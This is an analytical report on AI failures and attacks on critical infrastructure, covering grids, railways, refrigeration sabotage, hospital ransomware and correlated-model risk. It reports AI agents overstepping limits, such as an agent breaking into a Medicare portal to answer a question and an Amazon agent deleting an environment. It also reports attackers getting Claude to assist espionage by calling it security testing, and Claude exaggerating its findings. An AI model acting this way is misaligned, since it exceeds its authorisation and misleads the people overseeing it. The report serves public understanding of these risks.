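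Both break-ins started with a harmless aim, either answering a question or doing well on a test. A statistics portal became a target because it might have held an answer. An organisation therefore can't assume that agents will leave it alone just because it has nothing worth stealing.

### Railways, grids and trading

None of these failures happened in railway operation, grid control or trading on an exchange. An AI failure that stopped a national railway or blacked out a region would be hard to hide, but smaller ones could easily go unreported. So the lack of such cases here is poor evidence that AI rarely fails in these sectors.

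Limited use of AI probably helps explain why few failures have been reported in railways and grids, where the known systems mostly monitor and forecast. It explains less in finance, where firms have used automated programs to trade for decades, although few British firms let AI agents execute trades.

Other safeguards may also prevent harm when AI fails. A train protection system can apply the brakes, and an exchange can halt trading. If this happens often, operators should have records of near-misses in which a model gave a dangerous output and another safeguard prevented harm. Those records, if published, would be much better evidence that these safeguards work than a year without an accident.

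Failures may well have gone unreported, judging by how the other cases became public. Waymo tried to keep the number of stops confidential even though its cars were blocking streets in full view. Unnamed sources revealed the Amazon interruption, and OpenAI found the Medicare break-in only by searching old records. A trading firm that loses its own money through a model's mistake also has little reason to tell its competitors.

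### Which differences from ordinary faults appeared

A rough way to separate the AI's part in a failure from ordinary mistakes is to ask whether the failure would still have happened with a hand-written program in its place, given the same permissions and staff.

| Case | Ordinary mistake | What the AI added | Would a hand-written program have caused similar harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch benefits | Repayment rules that treated small errors as fraud | Scores without reasons | Probably |
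| Waymo | More requests than staff could answer | Uncertainty at some dark junctions | Yes, if it sent as many requests |
| Amazon | Excessive permissions | A drastic choice of repair | Only if somebody had programmed the deletion |
| Medicare | A security flaw in an old portal | A break-in to get an answer | No |

The Medicare case is the clearest example of a difference in kind, because the agent pursued a permitted goal by means that nobody had authorised. The Hugging Face break-in is a larger example, and Amazon's case may be a milder one. The agent's system permissions allowed it to delete the environment, but Amazon's engineers presumably didn't expect it to.

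Waymo's failure was mostly an ordinary design error. A company that adds cars without adding enough people to answer their requests would have the same problem even if the cars ran on hand-written rules. AI played some part, because Waymo added the requests to handle situations where the driving model might be wrong. The cars also shared one design and one group of assistants, so a single weakness affected hundreds of them. Human taxi drivers would have made more varied mistakes, and most would not have waited for remote help.

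In the Dutch case, a hand-written checklist could have discriminated by nationality just as the model did, and the repayment rules would have been equally harsh. But the checklist would have been easier to challenge, because a lawyer who obtained it could have pointed to the line about nationality, whereas officials using the model saw only a score. The model therefore probably made the discrimination harder to discover, even if not much worse.

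Waymo, Amazon and OpenAI responded to the failures by announcing changes to procedures, permissions or monitoring, and none presented retraining as the main solution. Such changes are quicker to make and easier to check than a retrained model, but they can leave the model's behaviour unchanged. In that case, they protect only against situations that the new rule or alarm covers.

None of these cases involved the predicted failures of model drift, adversarial inputs or small changes in data that produce very different answers. Such failures may be rare in practice, but they are also harder to notice than a blocked street or a test file left on a government server. The public learned how the Dutch model worked only after it had run for years and thousands of families had complained about the demands for money.

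## Reports of attacks on public systems, with and without AI

Attackers had cut off electricity, tampered with a chemical plant's safety system and stopped trains before anyone documented an AI model doing most of the work in an intrusion. These earlier attacks are a useful baseline for judging what AI adds, but "without AI" can only mean that nobody has found evidence that the attackers used it. A victim's records show which commands arrived, but rarely whether a person, an ordinary script or a language model wrote them. AI companies can often see what attackers ask their models to do, unless the attackers run a model on their own computers.

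### Power cuts in Ukraine and a shutdown in Saudi Arabia

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over operators' computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. The attackers had entered the companies' office networks months earlier through infected email attachments. They also sabotaged the equipment that linked the control rooms to the substations, so the companies had to send staff to close the breakers by hand. This worked because the substations could still run without remote control and the staff knew how to run them.

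A year later, attackers cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour by attacking a single transmission substation. This time they used a program that could send commands to grid equipment by itself, which investigators called Industroyer. Automated attacks on power grids thus predate today's AI agents. The program's component for disabling protective relays failed, apparently because of a coding mistake. The US and British governments attribute both attacks to Russian military intelligence.

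In 2017 attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers shut down a process if the pressure or temperature becomes dangerous, so disabling them removes one of the last protections against an explosion or gas leak. The malicious software unexpectedly triggered a shutdown. *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, a summary of a Financial Times analysis in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, says the attack could have caused a major accident without that shutdown. The plant had also shut down two months earlier, but engineers had thought the cause was an equipment fault.

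The Ukrainian companies deserve credit for the manual switching, and the designers of the Saudi plant's controllers deserve credit for the safe shutdown, but the coding mistake in Industroyer was luck.

### False stop signals on Polish railways

In August 2023, more than 20 trains in north-western Poland stopped after somebody broadcast a false emergency signal. Polish trains brake automatically when they receive a certain sequence of radio tones, and the old analogue system cannot check who sent it. The attackers used cheap radio equipment, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers test the limits of railway cybersecurity*. Services resumed within hours, and there were no reports of injuries.

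This attack didn't require access to any computer, and it shows how safety and security can conflict. Safety engineers want railway staff who see a danger to be able to stop every nearby train at once, but security engineers want proof of who is sending the signal. The Polish design made the attack easy but also limited the harm, because a false stop signal delays passengers, while a false signal to proceed could cause a collision.

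American trains have a similar weakness. Help Net Security reports that equipment costing less than $500 could let an attacker trigger their emergency brakes remotely. The flaw became known in 2012, and the industry doesn't expect to introduce fixes until 2027. Other attacks on railways have mostly affected information. In 2024, ransomware (software that locks files until the owner pays) disabled rail tracking systems in Pittsburgh, so operators couldn't see where their rail cars were. An attack on Ukraine's state railways disrupted services and temporarily forced staff to work on paper.

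### Polish wind farms and heating plants

On 29 December 2025, during snow and freezing weather, cyberattacks hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, two heating plants and a manufacturer in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, a national cyber response team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) covers the smaller heating plant.

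| Target | What the attackers achieved | Effect on energy supply |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Disabled controllers, which cut contact with the grid companies | None |
| Heating plant with almost 500,000 customers | Began overwriting data on more than 100 computers | None |
| Heating plant for about 50,000 residents | Stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system | None, because staff restarted them quickly |
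| Manufacturer | Ran a program that destroys files | Not applicable |

All the wind and solar farms had remote-access devices that accepted a password without a second check, and much of the equipment behind them still had its factory password. The destruction seems to have been partly automated. It went through the devices in order of network address and, if it failed at one, skipped the rest in that part of the network. Control-room computers with a different password survived.

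CERT Polska believes the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation at the farms, but that losing all 30 would not have destabilised the national grid at the time. The weakness the farms shared is still a concern, because companies in the industry commonly reuse passwords across sites. One stolen password can therefore give access to many small plants, and a few hundred of them together can matter as much to the grid as one large plant.

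The larger heating plant had security software that monitored decoy files, which no legitimate program needed to change. When the attackers' program started to alter them, the software blocked it. The attackers tried a slightly different version later that day and failed again.

The attackers reached the smaller heating plant through a wind farm. A grid company used a private mobile network to communicate with equipment at both sites, and a configuration mistake let any device on that network connect to any other. CERT Polska knows of no earlier real attack by this route. The attackers still had access when staff began the recovery at about 7:30 am. Staff reset the controllers and restored their programs from backups, which shortened the outage but erased records that investigators wanted.

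A contractor was doing maintenance at the plant that day, so staff first assumed that the contractor's engineers had made a mistake, and they reported the shutdown for information only. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the other attacks, but needed more than three months to confirm it. After the American outages of November 2026, by contrast, people looked for a hidden cause behind what seem to have been ordinary faults. Both guesses were reasonable, because an attack and a fault can look the same from a control room.

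The only sign of AI was in the program that attackers used against the manufacturer. One function had a different style from the rest and contained nonsensical comments, and CERT Polska concluded that a language model had probably written it. AI may have saved the attackers some typing, but a competent programmer would have written a better function. This one overwrote 32 bytes of a file, skipped 16 and repeated this, which destroyed about two-thirds of the file. The gaps were presumably meant to save time, but the function was much slower than overwriting everything.

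CERT Polska also found that the attackers' network of hijacked devices largely matched one used by a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. The FBI has linked that group to the FSB, Russia's security service.

### Refrigerators that heated the food

On the night of Sunday, 11 October 2026, attackers took control of refrigeration equipment across France. They apparently misused the defrost function, which normally warms the equipment briefly to melt ice, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Une cyberattaque contre les systèmes frigorifiques paralyse des centaines de supermarchés français* (2026). At a supermarket in Gradignan, a defrost cycle lasted eight hours and the temperature reached about 50°C, according to DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026). The attackers also disabled automated alerts, as Outlook India's *Shahid Kaveh* (2026)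 reports.

Shops threw away large quantities of food, and some refrigerators caught fire. French authorities counted at least 15 fires, according to Martin (2026) in *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*, while Cybernews' *France points the finger at Iran over fridge attacks* reports around 20. One supermarket owner estimated that the total cost could reach tens of millions of euros, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*. This is a rough guess, but it isn't implausible, since a loss of €50,000 at each of 700 sites would total €35 million.

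Reports differ on how many sites the October attack affected. Early counts came from the news agency AFP and from a Romanian government warning that Gândul covered in *Incident de securitate ce vizează vulnerabilități ale unor instalații frigorifice*. Diario TI's *Un ataque informático rompe la cadena de frío en supermercados de Francia* (2026) gives higher AFP figures but calls them provisional.

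| Figure reported by | What it covers | Sites in France |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques de l'Ingénieur | Intermarché and U supermarkets | About 250 to 300 |
| Gândul | Supermarkets of several chains | At least 350 |
| Diario TI | Intermarché, Netto, U and a few E.Leclerc stores | More than 400 |
| Martin | The French government's count of all commercial sites | About 700 |

These figures are compatible. The government's count came four weeks after the attack and includes butchers, a slaughterhouse and food factories as well as supermarkets. It may also include sites that lost nothing, since The Straits Times says attackers had "targeted" the 700 sites.

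The attackers targeted several small hydroelectric plants at the same time. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, called the effects there "moderate", according to Montana Public Radio's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026).

A second wave began on Sunday 1 November and affected more than 100 establishments, far fewer than in October but in many more countries. The Indian Express' *How hackers took control of supermarket fridges across Europe* counts eight countries and Martin at least 11. DomainTools Investigations lists Belgium, Luxembourg, Sweden, the Netherlands, Ireland, Estonia, Portugal, Italy, Finland, Germany and Romania, and also reports attempted attacks on British meat processors. The totals vary because some countries reported incidents later than others and some lists include failed attempts.

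The most worrying target was France's national blood service, where an attack on an equipment supplier affected cold rooms at three sites. *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the rooms were turned to 110°C. This was probably the setting rather than the temperature reached, because The Indian Express reports that alarms alerted staff, who moved the blood products before any were lost.

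DomainTools Investigations credits independent monitoring with saving the blood. That monitoring probably explains much of the difference from October, when the attackers could switch off the supermarkets' alerts. If a cold room at 4°C warms by one degree every ten minutes and its contents must stay below 10°C, staff have an hour to move them. An alarm that the attackers can't reach gives staff most of that hour, while a check the next morning comes too late.

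On 5 November, CISA, the FBI and three other US agencies warned that attackers were targeting refrigeration systems worldwide. The dangers they listed include fires, spoiled stock and harm to people who use unsafely stored food or medicine, according to Help Net Security's *US agencies warn attackers are targeting refrigeration systems*. Staff may also be unable to see the real temperatures. Freezers at US military stores malfunctioned in August, and the Defense Department was treating this as suspected hacking, according to a Reuters report cited by MeriTalk. Reuters identified at least six affected stores. Montana Public Radio reports that the Pentagon has not officially confirmed a cyberattack as the cause.

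### Default passwords and valid commands

The refrigeration attacks apparently needed little skill. DomainTools Investigations calls the method "trivial" because the controllers were reachable from the internet and still had default passwords and settings. Danfoss, which made many of the controllers, said most of the affected products were old. Support for one of its models ended in 2021, according to Diario TI. Danfoss had already described attacks in 2022 on refrigeration at 16 supermarkets in Russia and 40 stores in Israel.

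Researchers had found flaws in some newer Danfoss controllers before October, but no public evidence shows that the attackers used them. The attackers may not have needed a software flaw, because once they had access they could give the same commands as a technician, and the controllers carried them out correctly. Such an attack is hard to spot in the records because a malicious change to a defrost cycle looks much like maintenance.

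The equipment was disconnected fairly quickly. By 5 November, the number of controllers of the affected types that were reachable from the internet had fallen by 53%, according to figures Coker cites from the internet-scanning company Censys.

### Who was responsible, and whether they used AI

France formally blamed Iran on 9 November. Its intelligence and cyber agencies attributed the October attack to Shahid Kaveh, a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. They cited traces of Farsi, infrastructure the unit had used before, and similarities to its earlier intrusions. An outlet linked to the unit had also publicised the attack two days after it happened, according to Outlook India.

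The accusation fits the unit's record. In 2023 it got into controllers at American water utilities and put political messages on their screens. Many of the controllers had default passwords. A US government advisory, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), describes later attacks on controllers in the water, energy and government sectors. These attacks caused disruption and financial loss "in a few cases".

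But the French accusation covers only October, and outsiders can't fully check the evidence for it. Iran denies involvement. Cybernews cites a New York Times journalist's report that US intelligence agencies had only "low confidence" that Iran was responsible. Two pro-Russian hacking groups claimed the attacks in a video, although everything they disclosed was already public. Romania's cybersecurity director said he did not suspect a state.

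According to The Straits Times, Microsoft had privately tied Iran to the October attack too. But investigators have not publicly established who carried out the November wave, according to UA.News' *France links attack on supermarket freezers to Iran*.

There is no public evidence that AI played a part in either wave. The French authorities found that the group used a Chinese-made scanning tool to find refrigeration units on the internet, which ordinary scanning programs have been able to do for years. An attack that relies on default passwords doesn't need AI, though AI might have helped somebody write a script or choose targets.

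### Intrusions in which AI did much of the work

The best-known documented case is an espionage campaign. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers told the model that it was doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions.

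If people did only 10% to 20% of the work, the same team could attack five to ten times as many organisations. That estimate is probably too high, because the decisions left to people may have been the hardest part. The group succeeded against only a few of its targets. Claude also exaggerated its findings, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results. The attackers mostly used ordinary security tools, so AI changed the speed and scale of the campaign more than its methods. Some security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing too little technical evidence for others to check its claims.

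Dragos, an industrial security company, reported in 2026 that an unidentified attacker had used commercial AI models against several Mexican government bodies and a water utility in the Monterrey area. One of them, Claude, identified a system connected to the utility's industrial equipment as a valuable target and tried to log in. An ordinary login screen stopped the attempts, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the operational technology. AI seems to have helped an attacker with no known industrial experience recognise what was worth attacking.

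In finance, AI has reportedly made thefts faster. Business Standard reported that CERT-In, India's national cyber response team, described a campaign in which AI-driven tools cut the time between entering a system and causing harm from days to a few hours. In October, CERT-In had warned of attackers who used compromised applications and stolen login details to make fraudulent transfers. In a November update, it said attacks were still succeeding, even against some firms that had taken remedial measures.

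The shorter time matters because many firms have fewer people watching at night and at weekends. A four-hour attack can start and finish on a Saturday night, while a three-day attack will always overlap with a working day. Even with AI, the thieves still relied on stolen logins and compromised software to get in.

Business Standard also describes two American warnings from November 2026. The FBI said that criminals had used ARTEX, an open-source framework for authorised security testing, to automate several stages of intrusions. Three days later, Google reported that attackers had moved from asking AI for advice to using tools that work with little human involvement, including in live intrusions. Unlike the results from test ranges, these are real attacks, but as Business Standard describes them, neither warning identifies a power company or railway that lost service.

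A rise in the total number of attacks would be weak evidence of AI's influence, because the number was already growing quickly. Orange Cyberdefense, a security company, tracked about 1,500 cases of cyber extortion in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025, an average increase of about 36% a year, according to Adevărul. The company found about 7,500 cases in the first nine months of 2026. At that rate, the full-year total would be 10,000, or 41% more than in 2025. The growth rate has therefore changed little, although AI may have contributed to it in the later years. None of the incidents the company's team analysed was a fully automated attack run by AI.

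In the same article, Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who helped stop the WannaCry attack in 2017, says this is because most attackers won't spend money on sophisticated methods if they can trick somebody into revealing a password. Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, worries more that what state hackers learned from years of operations such as those in Ukraine could go into an AI model and support larger attacks. This is plausible, but the Mexican case is far from an example of it.

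### A picture of a broken bridge

In December 2025, a hoax picture that seemed to show serious damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster, England, spread on social media after a small earthquake. Network Rail stopped trains from crossing the bridge while it checked for damage. It found none and reopened the line after about an hour and a half. The hoax delayed 32 passenger and freight trains.

The picture was probably made with AI, though the public evidence is thin. The BBC reported that one of its journalists had put the picture through an AI chatbot, which identified possible alterations. A skilled person could have made a similar fake years earlier with ordinary editing software, but AI lets someone without that skill make one in minutes, before people know what an earthquake has damaged.

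Network Rail's decision was sensible even though the picture was false. Even a 1% chance that it was real would have justified a short delay to 32 trains to avoid a derailment. But the same reasoning applies to the next picture, and anyone can make another one more easily than the railway can send somebody to inspect a bridge.

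## How large the harm could be: past disruptions, simulations and forecasts

No known AI failure has blacked out a city, so the best evidence of how much harm one could do comes from blackouts and hospital shutdowns with other causes. A power cut stops a home ventilator whether the cause is a fallen tree, a hacker or a bad forecast. But the cause affects how long the power stays off and how many places lose it at once.

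### Deaths in two blackouts

Doctors rarely record a power cut as a cause of death, so researchers estimate excess deaths. This is the number of deaths minus the number expected without the power cut. The expected number is hard to estimate because deaths vary with the season, the weather and the day of the week.

New York City lost power at about 4:10 pm on 14 August 2003, when temperatures were above 32°C, and electricity was not back across the whole city until the following evening, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*. *Lights out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) modelled the city's daily deaths using data from 1987 to 2005, with a separate term for the days of the blackout. It estimated that accidental deaths rose by 122% and other deaths by 25%, for a total of about 90 excess deaths.

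A rise that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The review *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* gives the overall increase as 28%, so about 320 deaths would have been expected. If deaths are independent, random variation typically changes a total of that size by about 18, its square root.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 lasted about ten hours. In *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) trained three statistical models on earlier deaths and checked them by predicting deaths in each week of 2025 before the blackout. They used the best model to predict how many people would have died in the week of the blackout if the power had stayed on. In Spain, 167 more people died over three days than the model predicted (95% range 28 to 300). Officials had confirmed only seven deaths there.

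| | New York, 2003 | Spain, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time without power | Up to about a day | About 10 hours |
| Weather | Hot | Mild |
| Excess deaths | About 90 | 167 over three days |
| Excess deaths per million residents | About 11 | About 4 |
| Later in the month or week | Deaths stayed slightly high | No clear excess over the whole week |

The Spanish figure is much less certain. Spain would normally have almost 3,500 deaths in three days, so 167 more is a small increase. In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) used the country's own monitoring system and found 147 excess deaths, with a range from 35 fewer than expected to 330 more. Eleven of the 162 three-day periods they compared, from the same weeks of spring in six years, had a larger excess, so the rise could be chance. The power cut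 also interrupted the reporting of deaths to the monitoring system for several days.

Konstantinoudis and Riou describe the 167 deaths as a 2.4% increase, but the increase would be 4.8% relative to the monitoring system's expected total. The number of deaths is probably safer to use than the percentage.

The estimates show no clear increase in deaths in Portugal. At Spain's rate, Portugal would have had about 40 excess deaths, which is well within the estimated range of 65 fewer deaths to 73 more. The Portuguese result is therefore compatible with either no harm or harm at Spain's rate.

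Over the full week, the Spanish estimate fell to 72, with a range that includes zero. This may be because some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have, or because four more days of ordinary variation hid the effect. Anderson and Bell ruled out the first explanation for New York, where deaths stayed slightly above normal for the rest of August.

### Who dies, and why duration matters

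Older people seem to be most at risk, though the studies differ on which age group. Women aged 85 and over accounted for 98 of the 167 excess deaths in Spain, whereas García-García and colleagues found the largest increase among people aged 65 to 84. In New York, people aged 65 to 74 were the worst affected.

Some deaths in blackouts come from what people use in place of mains electricity. Four of the eight officially reported deaths in Spain and Portugal involved hazards such as carbon monoxide from generators or fires from candles. Other deaths are harder to trace to the power cut. When lifts stop, for example, someone with heart disease may have to climb ten floors, and if they collapse, the ambulance may take longer to arrive. In New York, 7.6% of households include someone who uses electric medical equipment.

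The length of a power cut matters partly because many of these devices have batteries. In *The association between power outages and cardiovascular and respiratory hospitalizations*, McBrien, Mork and colleagues (2026) studied American power cuts of at least eight hours, because many medical batteries last about that long and homes have time to become dangerously hot or cold. Among over 23 million people aged 65 or over, they found that emergency admissions for heart and circulatory disease rose by about 2% the day after a power cut, while admissions for lung disease rose by about 3% on the day itself.

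These percentages understate the danger to people without power because they also cover people who still had it. McBrien and colleagues counted a county as affected if at least 1% of its customers had lost electricity. If only 1% had lost it, admissions among them would have to triple to raise the county's total by 2%. In most affected counties the share without power was probably larger, so the increase among those people was probably smaller than that.

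The effects of an outage can also appear late. In *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*, Skarha and colleagues (2021) found that losing power after Hurricane Irma was associated with roughly 25% higher mortality among Florida nursing-home residents after a week and 10% after a month. In Texas in 2021, the higher mortality in nursing homes that lost power or water appeared three to five weeks after the storm, according to *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents*. Because a storm can kill people in other ways, these studies compare homes that lost power with homes in the same storm that didn't.

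At the excess death rates seen in Spain and New York, a power cut lasting between ten hours and a day in a country of 60 million people would lead to roughly 240 to 660 excess deaths. This estimate can't be extended to a week-long outage, because by then hospital generators may run out of fuel and water pumps may have stopped. A bad AI forecast that leaves too few power stations running would probably cause a short outage, since the stations still work. An AI agent or attacker that destroyed large transformers could cause a much longer one, because replacements often take more than a year to arrive.

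### Patients in hospitals under attack

Hospital cyberattacks show what happens when a service loses its computers but keeps its staff and electricity. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) studied ransomware attacks on American hospitals using records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. Patients already in hospital when an attack began were 34% to 38% more likely to die there, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

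People with long hospital stays tend to be sicker, so these patients might have died at a higher rate than those who left before the attack even if it hadn't happened. The researchers therefore measured the same difference at hospitals that weren't attacked and subtracted it. Suppose that at those hospitals, 6% of patients still there on a given day die, compared with 4% of those discharged earlier, and that at attacked hospitals the figures are 7% and 4%. The gap is three percentage points instead of two, so the researchers would attribute one point to the attack.

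The result depends on which hospitals serve as the comparison. An earlier version, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay's *Hacked to Pieces?*, covered 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. Deaths at attacked hospitals rose by 21% relative to those at other hospitals in the same state, or about one extra death for every 130 patients, though this narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Relative to hospitals that were attacked later, deaths rose by 36%, or about one extra death for every 83 patients.

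McGlave and colleagues found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some of the patients who died in hospital may otherwise have died soon after going home, or the effect may have been too small to detect over a longer period. The rise in hospital deaths was larger in attacks that forced hospitals to divert ambulances or delay care, which supports the idea that disruption caused the deaths.

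*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the estimated total as 69 to 76 Medicare patients over the six years, or about one a month. Its review of 59 studies identifies two groups at particular risk. One is people who need treatment within minutes or hours, such as those with strokes or major injuries. The other is people whose continuing treatment depends on digital systems and who can decline quickly without it, such as cancer patients in the middle of radiotherapy. The review also includes 184 harms described in Reddit posts. Clinicians checked these for relevance, but nobody could check whether each event had happened.

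An attack on one hospital can harm patients at others nearby. A study by Pham and colleagues, cited in the review, found that at hospitals near one under attack, the share of people with cardiac arrests outside hospital who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths at neighbouring hospitals across all the attacks they studied. Both findings can be right, because cardiac arrest patients are a small share of admissions and delay is unusually dangerous for them.

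An individual death is much harder to attribute to a disruption. In June 2024, ransomware disabled Synnovis, a company that runs laboratories for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. King's College Hospital later said that a long wait for a blood test was among several factors that contributed to a patient's death, according to the BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025). The BBC also cites a count of nearly 600 incidents linked to the attack. Patients' care suffered in 170 of them, but only one involved severe harm and 14 involved moderate harm.

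### How one failure spreads

An attack on a single laboratory company led two hospital trusts to cancel more than 10,000 appointments. This was a cascade, in which one service fails because it depends on another. The New York blackout also began with a cascade. A race condition had silently stopped the alarm software at an Ohio electricity company, so its operators didn't know their power lines were failing. Each lost line pushed more current onto the others, which then switched off in turn, until about 55 million people in the United States and Canada had no power.

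Protective equipment can contribute to a cascade while working as designed. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributed the Iberian blackout to rising voltage. Protective equipment disconnected generators because of the high voltage. This removed some of the equipment that could have limited the voltage, so it rose further and more generators disconnected.

Thapa and colleagues argue that AI can add routes for cascading failures that a map of cables and pipes would not show. For example, a water company's model might use a price forecast from a grid company's model to schedule pumps. If the forecast fails, the schedule may fail too, even though the two companies share no control system.

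Simulations can estimate how far a cascade of failures might spread, but the estimates depend heavily on the assumptions. In a well-known 2010 paper, *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues modelled two networks, which could represent a power grid and the communications that control it. To keep working, each node needed a particular partner in the other network and a connection to the main part of its own. The researchers removed some nodes at random and followed the failures back and forth between the networks until they stopped.

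If each node has four links on average, a single network of this kind keeps a connected core until it has lost about 75% of its nodes. Two such networks that depend on each other collapse after one of them loses about 39% of its nodes. The collapse is sudden, so a small additional loss near that point can cause a damaged system to fail completely.

But this model doesn't simulate the flow of electricity, its links are random, and nobody repairs or reroutes anything. In 2017, Mert Korkali and colleagues tested a more realistic version in which grid operators could use the communications network to limit the damage. In most cases, closer links between the two networks made cascading failures less likely. The original result is therefore good evidence that dependence between networks can be dangerous, but it can't reliably be used to predict the size of a real blackout.

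### When five operators share one model

A common-mode failure can hit several operators at once even if none of them depends on the others. Suppose five grid operators each use an AI model that fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, the chance of all five happening on the same day is 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion, which is about once in 27 million years.

Now suppose that a tenth of each operator's failures come from a model that all five share. The shared model fails on 0.1% of days, and when it does, all five operators fail. The chance of all five failing together on any given day rises to about one in 1,000, or once every 2.7 years.

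| | All failures independent | A tenth from a shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Days on which a given operator fails | 1% | About 1% |
| Days on which at least one operator fails | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Days on which all five fail | 1 in 10 billion | About 1 in 1,000 |

Each operator looks as reliable as before. A regulator who counted the days with any failure would see a slight improvement, because some failures now fall on the same day. There is also about a 69% chance that the first year will pass without a joint failure, so a year without one would provide little reassurance.

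The average number of failures hasn't changed either, but the harm may be much greater when operators fail together, because they can't help each other. If one of five grids is short of power, the other four can often supply it, but if all five are short, none has any to spare. During ransomware attacks, nearby hospitals took in most of the displaced patients, which they could not have done if the same attack had disabled them too.

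Using different suppliers reduces this danger less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, random errors would match only a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them, perhaps because they learned from much the same text.

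The 60% figure comes from test questions, so it is weak evidence of how often two control rooms would make the same mistake. But it undermines the assumption that different models provide independent opinions. The concentration of suppliers already measured in British finance makes the problem worse. In the Microsoft outage of November 2026, ordinary software failed for many organisations at once.

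### Trading programs that sell together

Financial firms can fail together without sharing a supplier, because each firm's sales change the prices the others see. Suppose ten funds each hold $1 billion of the same bond. Each fund's model sells $100 million whenever the price falls by a set amount, and each such sale lowers the price by another 0.25%.

If ten funds use models that sell at different points, one after a fall of 2%, another after 4%, another after 6% and so on, an initial fall of 2% triggers one sale. That sale brings the total fall to 2.25%, which is too small to trigger the next fund, so the selling stops. If all ten models sell after a fall of 2%, they lower the price by a further 2.5%, which is enough to trigger all ten again. The selling then continues until other investors step in or the funds have nothing left to sell, even though each model might be sensible for a fund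 that acted alone.

Ordinary trading programs caused something similar in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. In September 2010, American regulators reported that a fund company had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts (bets on the level of the share market) worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

High-frequency trading programs bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although there were few real buyers. Share indices fell 5% to 6% within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading gave buyers time to return, and prices soon recovered. By then, some shares had sold for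 a penny, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

The fund's program worked as its designers had specified, and as far as anyone knows, so did most of the others. The mistake was to treat trading volume as a sign that there were willing buyers. An AI model might learn a similar rule without anyone programming it. AI could also make sales less alike if firms train different models on different data.

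Financial authorities mostly regard it as plausible that AI could destabilise markets, but they can't yet measure the danger. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms using similar models could take similar positions and sell together under stress. It added that a model might learn that crises are profitable and act in ways that make them more likely. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board had raised a similar concern about correlated behaviour.

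The International Monetary Fund reported in October 2024 that AI-driven exchange-traded share funds replace their holdings about once a month, while typical actively managed ones do so less than once a year. The AI funds also traded more during the market turmoil of March 2020. This is weak evidence of herding, because there were few such funds and a fund can trade a lot without copying others.

Experiments with language models have been more reassuring. In 2025 Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, repeated some classic experiments on herding with language models in place of people. The models relied more on their own information and followed the crowd less than people had. They could still be led to herd by instructions to maximise profit, which is what a trading firm would want. The participants also had different private information, so independent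 reasoning would help much less if a false news report reached every agent at once, as in the tests by Wang and Saxena.

A stress test could examine these possibilities using firms' real holdings. Regulators already use such tests to check whether banks would survive a recession. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the FCA to run tests for shocks that involve AI. A useful test would require information on which firms use which models and how those models would behave in conditions they have never encountered. Firms can more easily say which models they use than how those models would behave.

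### What forecasters expect

The consultancy Gartner predicts that by 2028 a misconfigured AI system will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country. Express Computer reports one way this might happen: a model that balances a power grid could misclassify normal demand as a sign of instability, then unnecessarily isolate part of the grid or cut off customers. This is plausible, but it requires an AI that acts on a grid without approval, and most of the known examples only give advice.

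Gartner has published reasons why such a failure could happen, but none for expecting it by 2028. The report gives no probability or method. It also doesn't define a shutdown, so an hour without trains in one region might count, or only a national blackout might.

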